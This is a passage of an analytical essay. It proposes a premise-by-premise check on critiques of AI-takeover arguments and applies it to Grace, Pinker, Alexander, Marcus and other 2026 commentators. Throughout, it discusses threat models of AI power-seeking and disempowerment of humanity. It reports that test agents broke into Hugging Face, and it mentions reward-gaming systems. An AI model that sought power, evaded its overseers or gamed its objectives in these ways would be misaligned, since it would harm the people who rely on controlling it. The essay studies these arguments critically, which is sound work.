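0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

He later raised this total, so the estimates serve here only as an illustration.

| Claim the reviewer supposes true | Change to the estimates | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No machine can crave power | None | 5.1% |
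| Power-Seeking is half as likely | 0.65 becomes 0.325 | 2.6% |
| Power-Seeking and Disempowerment are each half as likely | 0.65 becomes 0.325, and 0.40 becomes 0.20 | 1.3% |
| Alignment Difficulty is half as likely, but Power-Seeking rises to 0.80 | 0.40 becomes 0.20, and 0.65 becomes 0.80 | 3.2% |

Halving one factor halves the product whatever the other factors are, so a reader can still use the method even if they think Carlsmith's numbers are much too high or too low.

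The last row is less obvious because each estimate assumes that the earlier premises are true. Suppose a critic shows that developers can easily align most kinds of system. The systems that are still hard to align may be more likely than average to seek power. In that case, the total falls by less than half, because the objection to one premise has also raised the estimate for the next. Thorstad leaves these conditions out when he restates the premises, which suits his purpose, but a reviewer who wants to multiply probabilities needs Carlsmith's original wording.

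### Grace's list as a model

Grace's 2022 list of counterarguments makes this check easy because it groups most of its objections by the step of the argument they deny. Grace sets out the argument in three steps: superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, their goals will probably be about as bad for us as an empty universe, and such systems could take control of the future. For nearly all the objections, she also describes what the world might look like if the objection is right, which gives readers something to look for.

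| Grace's objection | Step she files it under | Closest premise in Carlsmith's version | What we might see if she is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Businesses may prefer systems that push towards a result without taking every opportunity to achieve it | Goal-directedness | Power-Seeking | AI systems plan strategy for Walmart but rarely do anything shocking |
| AI may learn human values about as well as it learned what faces look like | Bad goals | Alignment Difficulty | Systems trained to care about what people care about usually do |
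| People owe their power mostly to shared knowledge, so one very clever system gains little by itself | Taking control | Disempowerment | Owners sell their systems' work and keep the proceeds |
| Taking over the universe costs too much to be worthwhile for most goals | Taking control | Power-Seeking | A system that tries to increase Amazon's market share sells people too much but never finds murder useful |

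The objection about faces answers Yudkowsky's argument that human values are fragile. He suggested that an AI whose values left out boredom might fill the future with one perfect moment repeated for ever. Grace replies that a face also looks wrong without a nose, but programs that generate faces almost never leave one out. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, and she thinks someone writing down human values from memory could forget boredom in a similar way. Her reply clearly engages Alignment Difficulty, but it may not succeed, because a system can learn what people value without acting on it.

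One of Grace's objections doesn't deny any particular step. She replaces "AI system" with "corporation" throughout and finds that the argument still seems to work, although nobody expects corporations to destroy humanity's future. The result of the check is still "premise engaged", because Carlsmith's total is the product of his six estimates, and anything that lowers the total must lower at least one of them. Grace adds that defenders may answer that corporations consist of people, or aren't clever enough, but that they then need to include these differences in their argument.

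A reader's comment below the list combines several results. The reader asks whether the argument requires AI to be sentient, and says that a computer can't get "angry, greedy, power hungry" because it isn't alive. That claim denies only features that the argument doesn't include. The reader also says that the worst a computer can do is give bad recommendations, which people can ignore. This claim engages Disempowerment, but it is wrong about today's agents, which broke into Hugging Face without anyone having to act on their recommendations. The reader also says that if people give AI control of everything, "that's on us". This claim has another target, since deciding whom to blame doesn't make the outcome less likely.

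### How often would two reviewers agree?

Suppose two reviewers sort 20 passages into those that engage a premise and those that don't, and match on 16, or 0.80 of them. If each puts half the passages in each group, they would match on about half by luck. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for luck:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

Zero means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The estimate is rough because it uses only 20 passages, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.95.

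Sixteen matches can also mean much less. Suppose each reviewer finds only two passages that engage a premise, and they pick different ones. They still match on 16 of the 20 passages, or 80%, but chance agreement would be 82%, so kappa is about −0.11. Reporting only the percentage of matches would hide the fact that they haven't agreed on a single passage that engages a premise.

I found no study that tests this procedure on criticisms of AI risk arguments, but research on straw men gives some idea of how hard it would be.

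People notice distortions fairly well when they can see the original. Younis wrote dialogues in which one speaker argues for a charity and another restates the argument, faithfully or not, before replying. Eighty-one people rated the accuracy of the restatements on a seven-point scale, giving the distorted ones an average of 2.54 and the faithful ones 4.88. Schumann (2022), in *Do People Perceive the Disagreement in Straw Man Fallacies?*, also reports that participants in earlier experiments spotted straw men easily. Her evidence is less direct because those participants rated how much they agreed with the speaker, and people can disagree without noticing a distortion.

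In *What makes a straw man acceptable?*, Schumann, Zufferey and Oswald (2019) found that people more readily accept a straw man that distorts an opponent's argument than one that distorts the opponent's standpoint. Critics of AI risk often discuss the arguments, so their distortions may be the kind readers accept more readily.

Noticing a distortion may not protect readers from it. In Younis's main experiments, with 200 people each, distorting an opponent's position lowered a speaker's trustworthiness by about 0.4 points out of seven and the perceived reasonableness of the reply by about 0.7. But it did not significantly affect how persuasive people found the speaker or which charity they chose.

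Agreement is much worse when people can't compare a claim with an original. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) studied the phrase "rather than" in language processing papers in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*. Four researchers judged whether the alternative each phrase rejected was a straw man, meaning something no competent author in the field would seriously defend. They found 7, 12, 40 and 42 straw men in the same 151 examples, and kappa between pairs of researchers ranged from 0.10 to 0.27.

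The published figures suggest two causes of disagreement. Six of the seven straw men found by the strictest coder were also among the 42 found by the most lenient, so those two disagreed mainly about how bad an example had to be. But the coders who found 42 and 40 had only about 16 in common, compared with 11 expected by chance. They had similar standards but applied them to different examples. Reviewers can reduce the first problem with shared definitions and practice examples, though these coders had both. Naming a target and copying out its premises should help with the second. The coders had no named opponent to check against, so their task was harder than a reviewer's.

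Discussion also helps. Cooper and colleagues had at least four people rate each of 52 critiques separately, then discuss them in meetings for seven or eight hours. The raters were not supposed to change a score just because others disagreed. By the end, all but three of the large disagreements had shrunk to 0.3 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the large disagreements had arisen because raters read the text differently or had different views of how much detail a critic must give.

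### Can a language model do the check?

Language models don't yet resolve these disagreements. In Zamaraeva and colleagues' study, GPT-6 models agreed with the human coders about as poorly as the humans agreed with each other, with kappas between 0.14 and 0.27. Cooper and colleagues found that GPT-5's ratings differed from their main rater's by an average of 0.208, while a second human's differed by 0.139. Claude Opus 4 rated the strength of the mistaken objection about Aunt Dahlia at 0.9.

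In *ArgBench* (2026), a set of tests on argumentation, the best model scored 0.87 at detecting *ad hominem* attacks, but 0.13 at detecting fallacies in general on one dataset and 0.51 on another. That fits Stevens's point, because a reader can see an insult in the text but often can't see a distortion there. But the general tests cover many kinds of fallacy, so the low scores may have little to do with straw men.

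A straw man may also mislead a model. In *Truth or Sophistry?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argued against models' correct answers to factual questions for up to three rounds. Llama-3.1-405B, a 2024 model, kept its correct answer 57% of the time against straw-man arguments, compared with 88% against slippery-slope arguments. Newer models may do better, but a reviewer who uses one should give it the original argument along with the criticism and check its answer.

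### Too much charity and shifting versions

A reviewer can be too generous when looking for the nearest premise objection, because almost any remark about AI resembles a good objection if we change enough words. "Robots are silly" could become "Robotics is progressing too slowly for AI to do without human workers", but the critic gave no reason to think so. Cooper and colleagues had the same difficulty with vague critiques that suggested an obvious good one, and disagreed about how much credit to give them. A criticism is "repairable" if the critic's own reasons support the new claim. If the reviewer has to supply the reasons, the result is "absent feature only", however good the new objection is.

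Too much charity towards proponents produces an iron man, which is unfair to any critic who answered the weaker argument.

Proponents can also switch versions during a debate, defending a weak claim when a critic objects and then going back to relying on a strong one. Thorstad quotes three accounts of instrumental convergence that state only Goal Realization, the weakest of the claims he distinguishes, although he thinks the argument for catastrophe needs the strongest. To prevent such switching, the reviewer should write down one version at the start and judge the objection against it. If the proponent switches to another version, the reviewer can repeat the check but should record that the objection engaged the first.

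Sometimes an argument uses the same word in two senses. Grace objects that "goal-directed" may mean one thing when proponents explain why companies will build such systems and another when they explain why the systems are dangerous. She imagines a household robot that runs on a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". It reliably tidies the house, which is what a buyer wants, but never looks for new ways to get houses tidied. If companies mostly want systems like that, the argument that they will build goal-directed systems doesn't support the claim that those systems will be dangerous.

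### Checking what proponents say about critics

The same steps work when a proponent describes a critic. The reviewer finds the critic the proponent names, quotes the critic's reasons, and asks which of those reasons the proponent's reply would weaken.

Suppose a proponent writes, "LeCun thinks AI is safe because it has no survival instinct, but a machine can protect itself without one." This fairly answers the main argument of his 2019 essay with Zador but doesn't fairly describe his whole position. In the debate that followed, he gave five reasons that don't depend on instincts, such as the claim that people could correct a machine's objectives. The reply addresses none of them, and LeCun would not accept its summary of his view.

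Another reader tries to answer Grace's objections in a comment below her list, with mixed results. Grace argues that slightly misaligned AI may not be catastrophic, because people's values also differ from each other's. The reader replies that an AI with its makers' values might ignore much of humanity and worsen existing inequalities of power. That concern is serious, but it belongs to a different argument, because Grace was comparing such an AI with a future shaped by other people's values. Grace also argues that AI systems may have only short-term goals, and the reader replies that a fast enough system could do enormous damage in a short time. This reply engages her reason, because if it is true, a short-term goal offers less protection than she suggests.

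## How do the dismissals of 2026 fare under this check?

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned as a researcher at Anthropic, wrote on X that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His former colleague Evan Hubinger agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. Almost every news site and cable show covered the story, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026).

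Sceptics replied in essays, interviews and open letters. If they name the argument they reject, the check uses that argument. Otherwise it uses Carlsmith's six premises. The earliest piece covered here appeared in July, before Coxon resigned.

### Films and faulty sandboxes

The July piece, an essay in the online magazine Persuasion, replies to Andrea Miotti's call in the same magazine for a treaty to ban superintelligence. The writer says everyone knows the scenario in which machines "rise up, take over, and decide to wipe us all out" because it is a persistent trope of science fiction. The trope may explain why the scenario feels familiar, but it doesn't make any premise of the argument for AI risk less likely.

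The writer then denies three "pillars" of the argument. The first is that we can measure intelligence and compare it between people and machines. The writer thinks intelligence is a subjective judgement, like beauty. Carlsmith doesn't need a measure of intelligence, because Possibility concerns particular tasks such as hacking, and we can test whether a machine hacks better than people without measuring its intelligence. The writer's better point is that lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions, so a system that passes the exam may still be a poor lawyer. That is an objection to Possibility, though a weaker one for agents that already do the work itself, as in software.

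The next pillar is self-improvement without limit. Carlsmith's version of the risk argument doesn't use it, but the version with an intelligence explosion does, so here the writer is responding to a different argument. The essay's main objection is that virtually all real processes reach a steady state. That is probably true, but a process can level off at a high level, so the objection also needs a reason to think AI will level off before it becomes dangerous.

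The last pillar is that AI systems will "grow their own goals" independently of human direction. Denying this engages Alignment Difficulty. A proponent can reply that a goal needn't appear spontaneously to be the wrong one. The boat-racing system that circled for points was following a score that people had chosen. But the essay also gives a reason for optimism, since users can now click on a chatbot's reasoning to read it. Developers have a better chance of catching a bad goal if they can read what a system is planning, but they have to read it in time. According to Singal in *How To Navigate the Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, OpenAI had its agents' reasoning on file but learned of the Hugging Face break-in only when Hugging Face told it.

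The writer also says the argument becomes much more plausible if we replace "destroy humanity" with "save humanity". AI might, for example, design vaccines as well as viruses. That possibility is relevant to the argument from misuse, but the comparison is a weak reply to Carlsmith, because a drug can be far more likely to cure patients than to kill them and still kill one in twenty.

Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, has made similar points in interviews. In September he told the podcast host Yascha Mounk that existential risk from AI is "mainly there because of science fiction", and ranked it with the risk of aliens landing tomorrow. In October he said the public fears that AI systems will "come alive and realise they're being exploited and rise up", according to the transcript in Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*. Many people may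 well have this fear, and Kaplan is entitled to call it baseless. But none of Carlsmith's premises requires a machine that comes alive or resents its treatment, so the result is "absent feature only".

His reading of the Hugging Face break-in is more useful. He makes three claims about it to Mounk:

- OpenAI had switched off the models' safety controls for the test. Kaplan compares this to cutting a car's brake line to see what happens, and he thinks it was a reasonable thing to do.
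- The thousand agents were one program running many times in parallel, so the image of a recruited horde is wrong.
- The agents didn't "break out". The test environment failed, and OpenAI was incompetent and negligent.

The point about the controls fairly limits the evidence, because a test without them tells us less about products that have them. The point about one program is less reassuring than Kaplan suggests. If each of 1,000 independently designed agents has a 1% chance of joining an attack, about ten will join. If the agents are all copies with a 1% chance of a shared fault, usually none will join, but one time in a hundred nearly all will. The average is the same, but the bad case is far worse, and a developer can't rely on some copies to restrain the others.

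The claim about negligence addresses both Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment, because if carelessness caused the break-in, competent testing could prevent the next one. Proponents can answer that they expect carelessness because companies are in a hurry, and that this company was among the best in the world at building such systems. Kaplan would then need a reason to expect more care in future. He regards product liability as one of the real issues, and the threat of a lawsuit does give companies a reason to test properly. That threat works best when courts would still be able to enforce their judgments after the harm.

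### A machine that needs technicians

Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* is an opinion essay by a former physicist who helped set up an AI institute at the University of Surrey. He rejects the idea of "a digital god awakening and launching a Hollywood-style war against humanity". Without the god, the awakening and the war, he still has the argument that AI depends on electricity, cooling, chips, technicians and long supply chains, and that in most scenarios a machine stops when people interrupt any of these. That is a premise objection to Disempowerment. The usual reply is that depending on technicians doesn't put them in charge, and that the dependence may shrink as machines take over their work.

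The writer adds that a true superintelligence would understand that destroying the support system it depends on would be self-defeating. This is a good reason to doubt that such a system would kill everyone soon. But it assumes that the system would care about staying in operation, as proponents of instrumental convergence expect. A system that wants to keep its power supply has a reason to keep the technicians alive, but also a reason to make sure they never turn it off. The argument therefore gives some support to Power-Seeking.

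He accepts more of the case for concern than his title suggests. He worries about incomplete systems that pursue narrow objectives and have access to critical infrastructure, and he thinks an advanced AI would be more likely to gain control by misleading people and manipulating institutions than by using killer robots. Quoting only what he says about the digital god would present the weakest part of his argument as the whole.

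The writer himself predicts that AI will be an expensive disappointment. If frontier systems cost too much for what they do, people have less reason to build them, which makes Incentives, a premise few critics dispute, less likely. But Carlsmith's premises cover the years up to 2070, so the disappointment would have to last. The writer compares it to the "AI winters" of the 1970s and early 1990s, when funding dried up, but both ended.

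### Who gets to say so

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an October essay for Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball says the real counter-argument is "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing". He doesn't offer a trope sentence. In his view, the AI industry has set the terms of the debate by drawing on a long cultural history of stories about intelligent machines and on a myth of super-smart men. He asks why journalists treated Coxon, a 27-year-old junior researcher, as an authority, and quotes the linguist Emily Bender on "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

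The result is "another target". If Ball is right about every detail of the news coverage, all six premises are as likely as they were before. His question about expertise matters to readers whose only reason for concern is that Hubinger said "more than 10%". They should give the number less weight, because building language models doesn't make anyone an expert on how societies collapse. Readers who were persuaded by an argument should instead look for a faulty step in it.

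Ball also mentions facts that don't fit a story that the industry imposed. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers.

One remark in the essay could be developed into an objection to Incentives. Ball complains of a capitalistic story that makes technical progress seem like a law of nature. A reviewer could add that people choose whether to build these systems, and that the public could remove much of the reward for building them if it stopped regarding them as inevitable. The essay doesn't make that argument, so the reviewer should mark it as an addition.

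Paris Marx, in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, is blunter about motives. He compares the scenario to "the plot of a blockbuster science fiction movie" and advises caution about the industry's account of where AI is heading. The comparison doesn't show whether the scenario's premises are true, for the reasons Yudkowsky gave in 2007. Sceptics disagree about the industry's motives. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised AI companies for years, thinks there is good reason to believe that people at some of them are sincere.

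### From takeover to extinction

Marcus (2026) wrote *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* in reply to Coxon's television appearance. His subtitle refers to "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies", and he accuses "Doomers" of imagining "a war-to-beat-all-wars between humans and machines". The war is a trope, because people could lose control gradually or without a fight. But Marcus clearly identifies the claim he is disputing, which he takes to be that everyone may be dead within five years. He assumes that this claim rests on something like the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

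He then separates the steps and says what he thinks of each:

| Step | Marcus's view | Premise of Carlsmith's it concerns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI becomes superintelligent | Not yet, but presumably it will | Possibility |
| Machines try to take over the world | Not now or any time soon | Power-Seeking |
| People can't unplug them | He doubts it, but grants it for the sake of argument | Disempowerment |
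| The machines kill every human being | Nobody has explained convincingly how this would happen | None |

Marcus focuses mostly on the last row. He calls Yudkowsky and Soares's book the best attempt he has seen at explaining how AI would kill everyone, but finds that explanation weak. His objection addresses a premise of their argument, since their title says that everyone dies. It barely affects Carlsmith's argument, because Carlsmith counts permanent loss of control as a catastrophe even if people survive.

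Extinction can be much less likely than existential catastrophe, which includes other permanent losses. Carlsmith's 2021 estimates for the first five premises multiply to about 5.4%. If a takeover had only a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, the risk of extinction from this route would be about 0.5%, but Carlsmith's total for existential catastrophe would still be about 5.1%. A headline claiming that AI won't kill all humans can therefore be right about extinction without addressing the larger risk. Yudkowsky and Soares might reply that nobody can predict how a much stronger player will win, just as a beginner can't predict how a grandmaster will beat them. That would explain why they don't describe in detail how an AI would win, but Marcus can still ask why winning should require killing everyone.

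*AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that Marcus warned in October that AI will kill people and that companies can't be left to regulate themselves, so it would be unfair to count him among people who think AI is harmless.

Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the RAND Corporation, objects to the same step. The Los Angeles Times quotes him calling forecasts of extinction "prophecies", because each relies on untestable assumptions about how events would lead to everyone's death. He and his colleagues had examined three ways it might happen: nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate. They concluded that extinction "cannot be ruled out", but that anyone attempting it would have to overcome significant constraints. This is more helpful than calling the idea a film plot,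 since a proponent can reply by naming a constraint and explaining how an AI would get round it. However, a superintelligent system might try other methods, and a forecast that humanity will be fine also rests on untestable assumptions.

Another critic of Yudkowsky and Soares argues that their case does depend on a trope, the machine that wakes up. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters*, published in November, accuses them of retreating from the prediction that AI will develop malign intentions to the claim that it doesn't matter whether AI has intentions at all. The writer thinks much of their argument makes sense only if machines become conscious. "Machines aren't conscious" is a trope objection if the argument doesn't need consciousness. The essay claims it does, and a reviewer has to test that claim before dismissing it. A reviewer can look for something that Yudkowsky and Soares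 predict an AI will do and that an unconscious machine couldn't do. Their example of the chess program Stockfish suggests that winning doesn't require consciousness, since they say Stockfish will beat you whether or not you define what it does as "wanting" to win.

### Pinker and Alexander

Steven Pinker, who has long disputed AI risk arguments, had a public correspondence about them with Scott Alexander in the autumn. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, challenged him to a debate on 20 September. According to a list of links published with a podcast by Shapira, the stakes were $5,000 against $1,000. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined because he regards such debates as "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", and offered written arguments instead. Alexander answered them in his own open letter, and Pinker (2026) replied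 at length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* on 23 November.

Four objections come up on Pinker's side of the exchange:

1. Intelligence is not a single quantity that runs from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. Any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.
2. Doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate.
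3. They imagine an AI that single-mindedly pursues one goal.
4. AI relies on chips and electricity that people produce.

Alexander quotes in full the objection that intelligence isn't a single quantity, and he answers it at length. He says that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that he needs nothing more philosophical than this. He cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI systems' scores on any given benchmark. He also mentions a 2017 joke paper about whether machines could ever be larger than people. A cruise ship is bigger than a person, even though one could object that size isn't a single quantity either, since a snake is long but not tall.

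Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* gives a fuller version of Pinker's objection, pointing out that we can extrapolate along a scale only if equal steps on it represent equal amounts. The forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, then extended the line to human-level AI by 2027. But the stages of childhood may not be equal distances along one dimension. This is a good objection to forecasts that give dates. It doesn't refute Alexander, whose argument requires only that each generation be better than the last.

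Carlsmith's argument requires even less. Suppose the best human scores 100 on every task, and an AI system scores 130 on hacking, 110 on persuasion and 20 on running a chip factory. It makes no sense to ask whether this system is more intelligent than a person, but it already meets part of Carlsmith's definition of a powerful system. If its scores all rise by 10 a year, it will match the best human at running a chip factory in eight years and then pass them. Alexander makes this point when he says uneven abilities are a phase, and a system that keeps improving will eventually overtake people even at its worst subjects. Pinker could reply that people will have those eight years to notice and correct problems.

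So the first half of the objection denies a feature that Carlsmith's argument doesn't use. The second half, about observation and experiment, does address Disempowerment. Even a brilliant drug designer has to wait for trial patients to get better or worse. If an AI system needs years of experiments before it can build a decisive weapon, people have years to find the laboratory. Test scores and cruise ships don't bear on this. A better reply is that experiments differ in how long they take. An agent can test malicious code in seconds and a persuasive message in an afternoon, so the need for experiments protects us more from new diseases than from hacking or manipulation.

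Alexander is also a little unfair to Pinker's record. He writes that at each stage Pinker seemed to find it implausible that AI would get any more intelligent, and cites, for example, a 2023 remark, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Someone can doubt exponential improvement and still expect steady improvement. But correcting this wouldn't help Pinker much, because he has since admitted that he underestimated what language models would be able to do, according to IT Home's *哈佛大学心理学家* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Decoder's report on his letter.

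**A desire to dominate.** IT Home reports that Pinker objects to scenarios such as the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns the Earth and everyone on it into paperclips, because they assume an AI would want to dominate. In the letter, he calls most doom scenarios "preposterous" and names this one first. The example fits the objection poorly, because the machine wants only paperclips, and Singal notes that proponents often use it to explain why an AI needn't be malicious. Readers had raised the same problem after an earlier debate, in which Pinker mocked the idea of an "alpha-male lust for domination". One commenter on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* regretted that he had argued for years without showing any familiarity with instrumental convergence. The result of the check is still "absent feature only".

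IT Home's explanation of the paperclip maximiser adds that the scenario presupposes an AI that madly pursues one goal, a complaint Pinker has made before. This addresses Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking, since a system that also cares about people, laws and instructions has reasons not to take over. But an AI that aims to make both paperclips and staples is no safer than one that aims to make only paperclips. For additional goals to make an AI safer, concern for people must be among them and carry enough weight.

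Alexander holds that a machine can end up with goals its builders never intended, as Robbins (2026) reports in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical scorecard in the novelist's voice. This responds to the right premise, and the boat-racing and shield-gathering systems support it. But it doesn't show that the unintended goals will crowd out all the others, so Pinker's objection still has some force, as does Thorstad's better-developed version of it.

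According to Robbins, Pinker regards AI's reliance on human industry for chips and electricity as insurance against apocalypse, while Alexander expects people to hand over the power themselves. This is a dispute about Disempowerment, because they disagree about whether the people who can stop a dangerous system will still be able and willing to do so when it matters.

The *AI 2027* passage that opens Pinker's November reply already contains an answer to this objection. Before the AI kills anyone, it spends about three months "tiling the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels". By then it has its own chips and electricity. Pinker can still say that people would never let things go that far, but he would have to argue against the earlier part of the story, in which the AI behaves well until everyone trusts it.

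Pinker mostly ridicules the passage, under the heading "Really? Really?", a phrase he takes from Alexander's letter. The story does sound far-fetched, as any scenario this detailed must, but showing that it is improbable barely lowers the probability of Disempowerment, which could happen in many other ways. *AI 2027* invited some of this ridicule by telling such a specific story. Its dates are a fairer target. Pinker notes that 2027 was the forecast's most likely year when it was published in April 2025, though the median estimates were later. If 2027 passes quietly, that will count against the forecast's timing, but much less against a claim about the years up to 2070.

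Pinker also objects more generally, in remarks quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), that people who worry about AI build long chains of abstract reasoning, "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". Long chains do weaken a conclusion. If six steps each have an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before, the chance that all are true is only 26%. At 50% each, it is 1.6%. But this is a reason to write out the steps and multiply their probabilities, as Carlsmith did, and even a 1.6% chance of the end of humanity would be alarming. To bring the overall probability close to zero, Pinker has to show that at least one step is very unlikely, or that several have probabilities well below 50%.

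Pinker also dislikes the numbers. He reports that Alexander has put the chance of extinction at between one in five and one in three, and Robbins quotes Pinker calling such estimates "moods with decimal points". The spread in Alexander's figures does suggest a lot of guesswork. But if nobody can estimate the probability, that is no more reason to think it low than high.

Pinker and Alexander end up closer than their tone suggests. According to IT Home, Pinker takes the dangers of bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight, accountability and human control. Alexander wants more safety research and an international agreement to slow AI down. Someone who thinks AI agents need constraints accepts that they may do things nobody wants. Pinker and Alexander disagree about whether ordinary engineering will catch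 such behaviour before it becomes impossible to correct, and Pinker's remarks about dominance don't help settle that.

### A sceptic who grants the technology

Dan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, offers a contrast because his position contains no trope to strike out. In a conversation with Mounk, he says that people are building "thinking, understanding, agentic machines" that will transform the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and faster. He thinks we shouldn't dismiss worries about a misaligned superintelligence killing everyone, but he finds the arguments for that scenario "not very persuasive".

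Williams therefore accepts Possibility, and Incentives too, since he describes a huge investment already under way. His doubts must concern the later premises, so a proponent trying to change his mind need not argue about what AI will be able to do. He also believes that even well-behaved superintelligent AI would change the world radically, so he does not see a low probability of takeover as a reason to relax.

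In the same conversation, Mounk brings up Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's paper *AI as Normal Technology*, which critics of AI risk often cite. He takes its main point to be that companies are slow to adopt new technology, and observes that this needn't conflict with worries about existential risk. A publisher may take ten years to start using AI translation, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't have to wait for a customer to adopt them.

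### The results side by side

| Piece | Result | Premise touched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persuasion essay | Premise engaged; different argument engaged on runaway improvement and on vaccines | Possibility, Alignment Difficulty |
| Kaplan in Lehmann, on machines that "come alive" | Absent feature only | None |
| Kaplan in Mounk, on the Hugging Face break-in | Premise engaged | Alignment Difficulty, Disempowerment |
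| Live Science essay | Premise engaged | Incentives, Disempowerment |
| Ball | Another target; one remark repairable | Incentives, after repair |
| Marcus | Premise engaged | Power-Seeking, Disempowerment, and the step from takeover to extinction in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument |
| Vermeer in the Los Angeles Times | Different argument engaged | None of the six; the step from takeover to extinction |
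| Pinker, on intelligence as a quantity | Absent feature only | None |
| Pinker, on observation and experiment | Premise engaged | Disempowerment |
| Pinker, on a desire to dominate, as reported by IT Home | Absent feature only | None |
| Pinker, on chips and electricity, as reported by Robbins | Premise engaged | Disempowerment |
| Williams in Mounk | Premise engaged | One or more of Alignment Difficulty, Power-Seeking and Disempowerment |

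These are hand-picked cases, so the table can't show how common each result is among critics of AI risk. That would take a random sample of articles and at least two reviewers who sort them separately.
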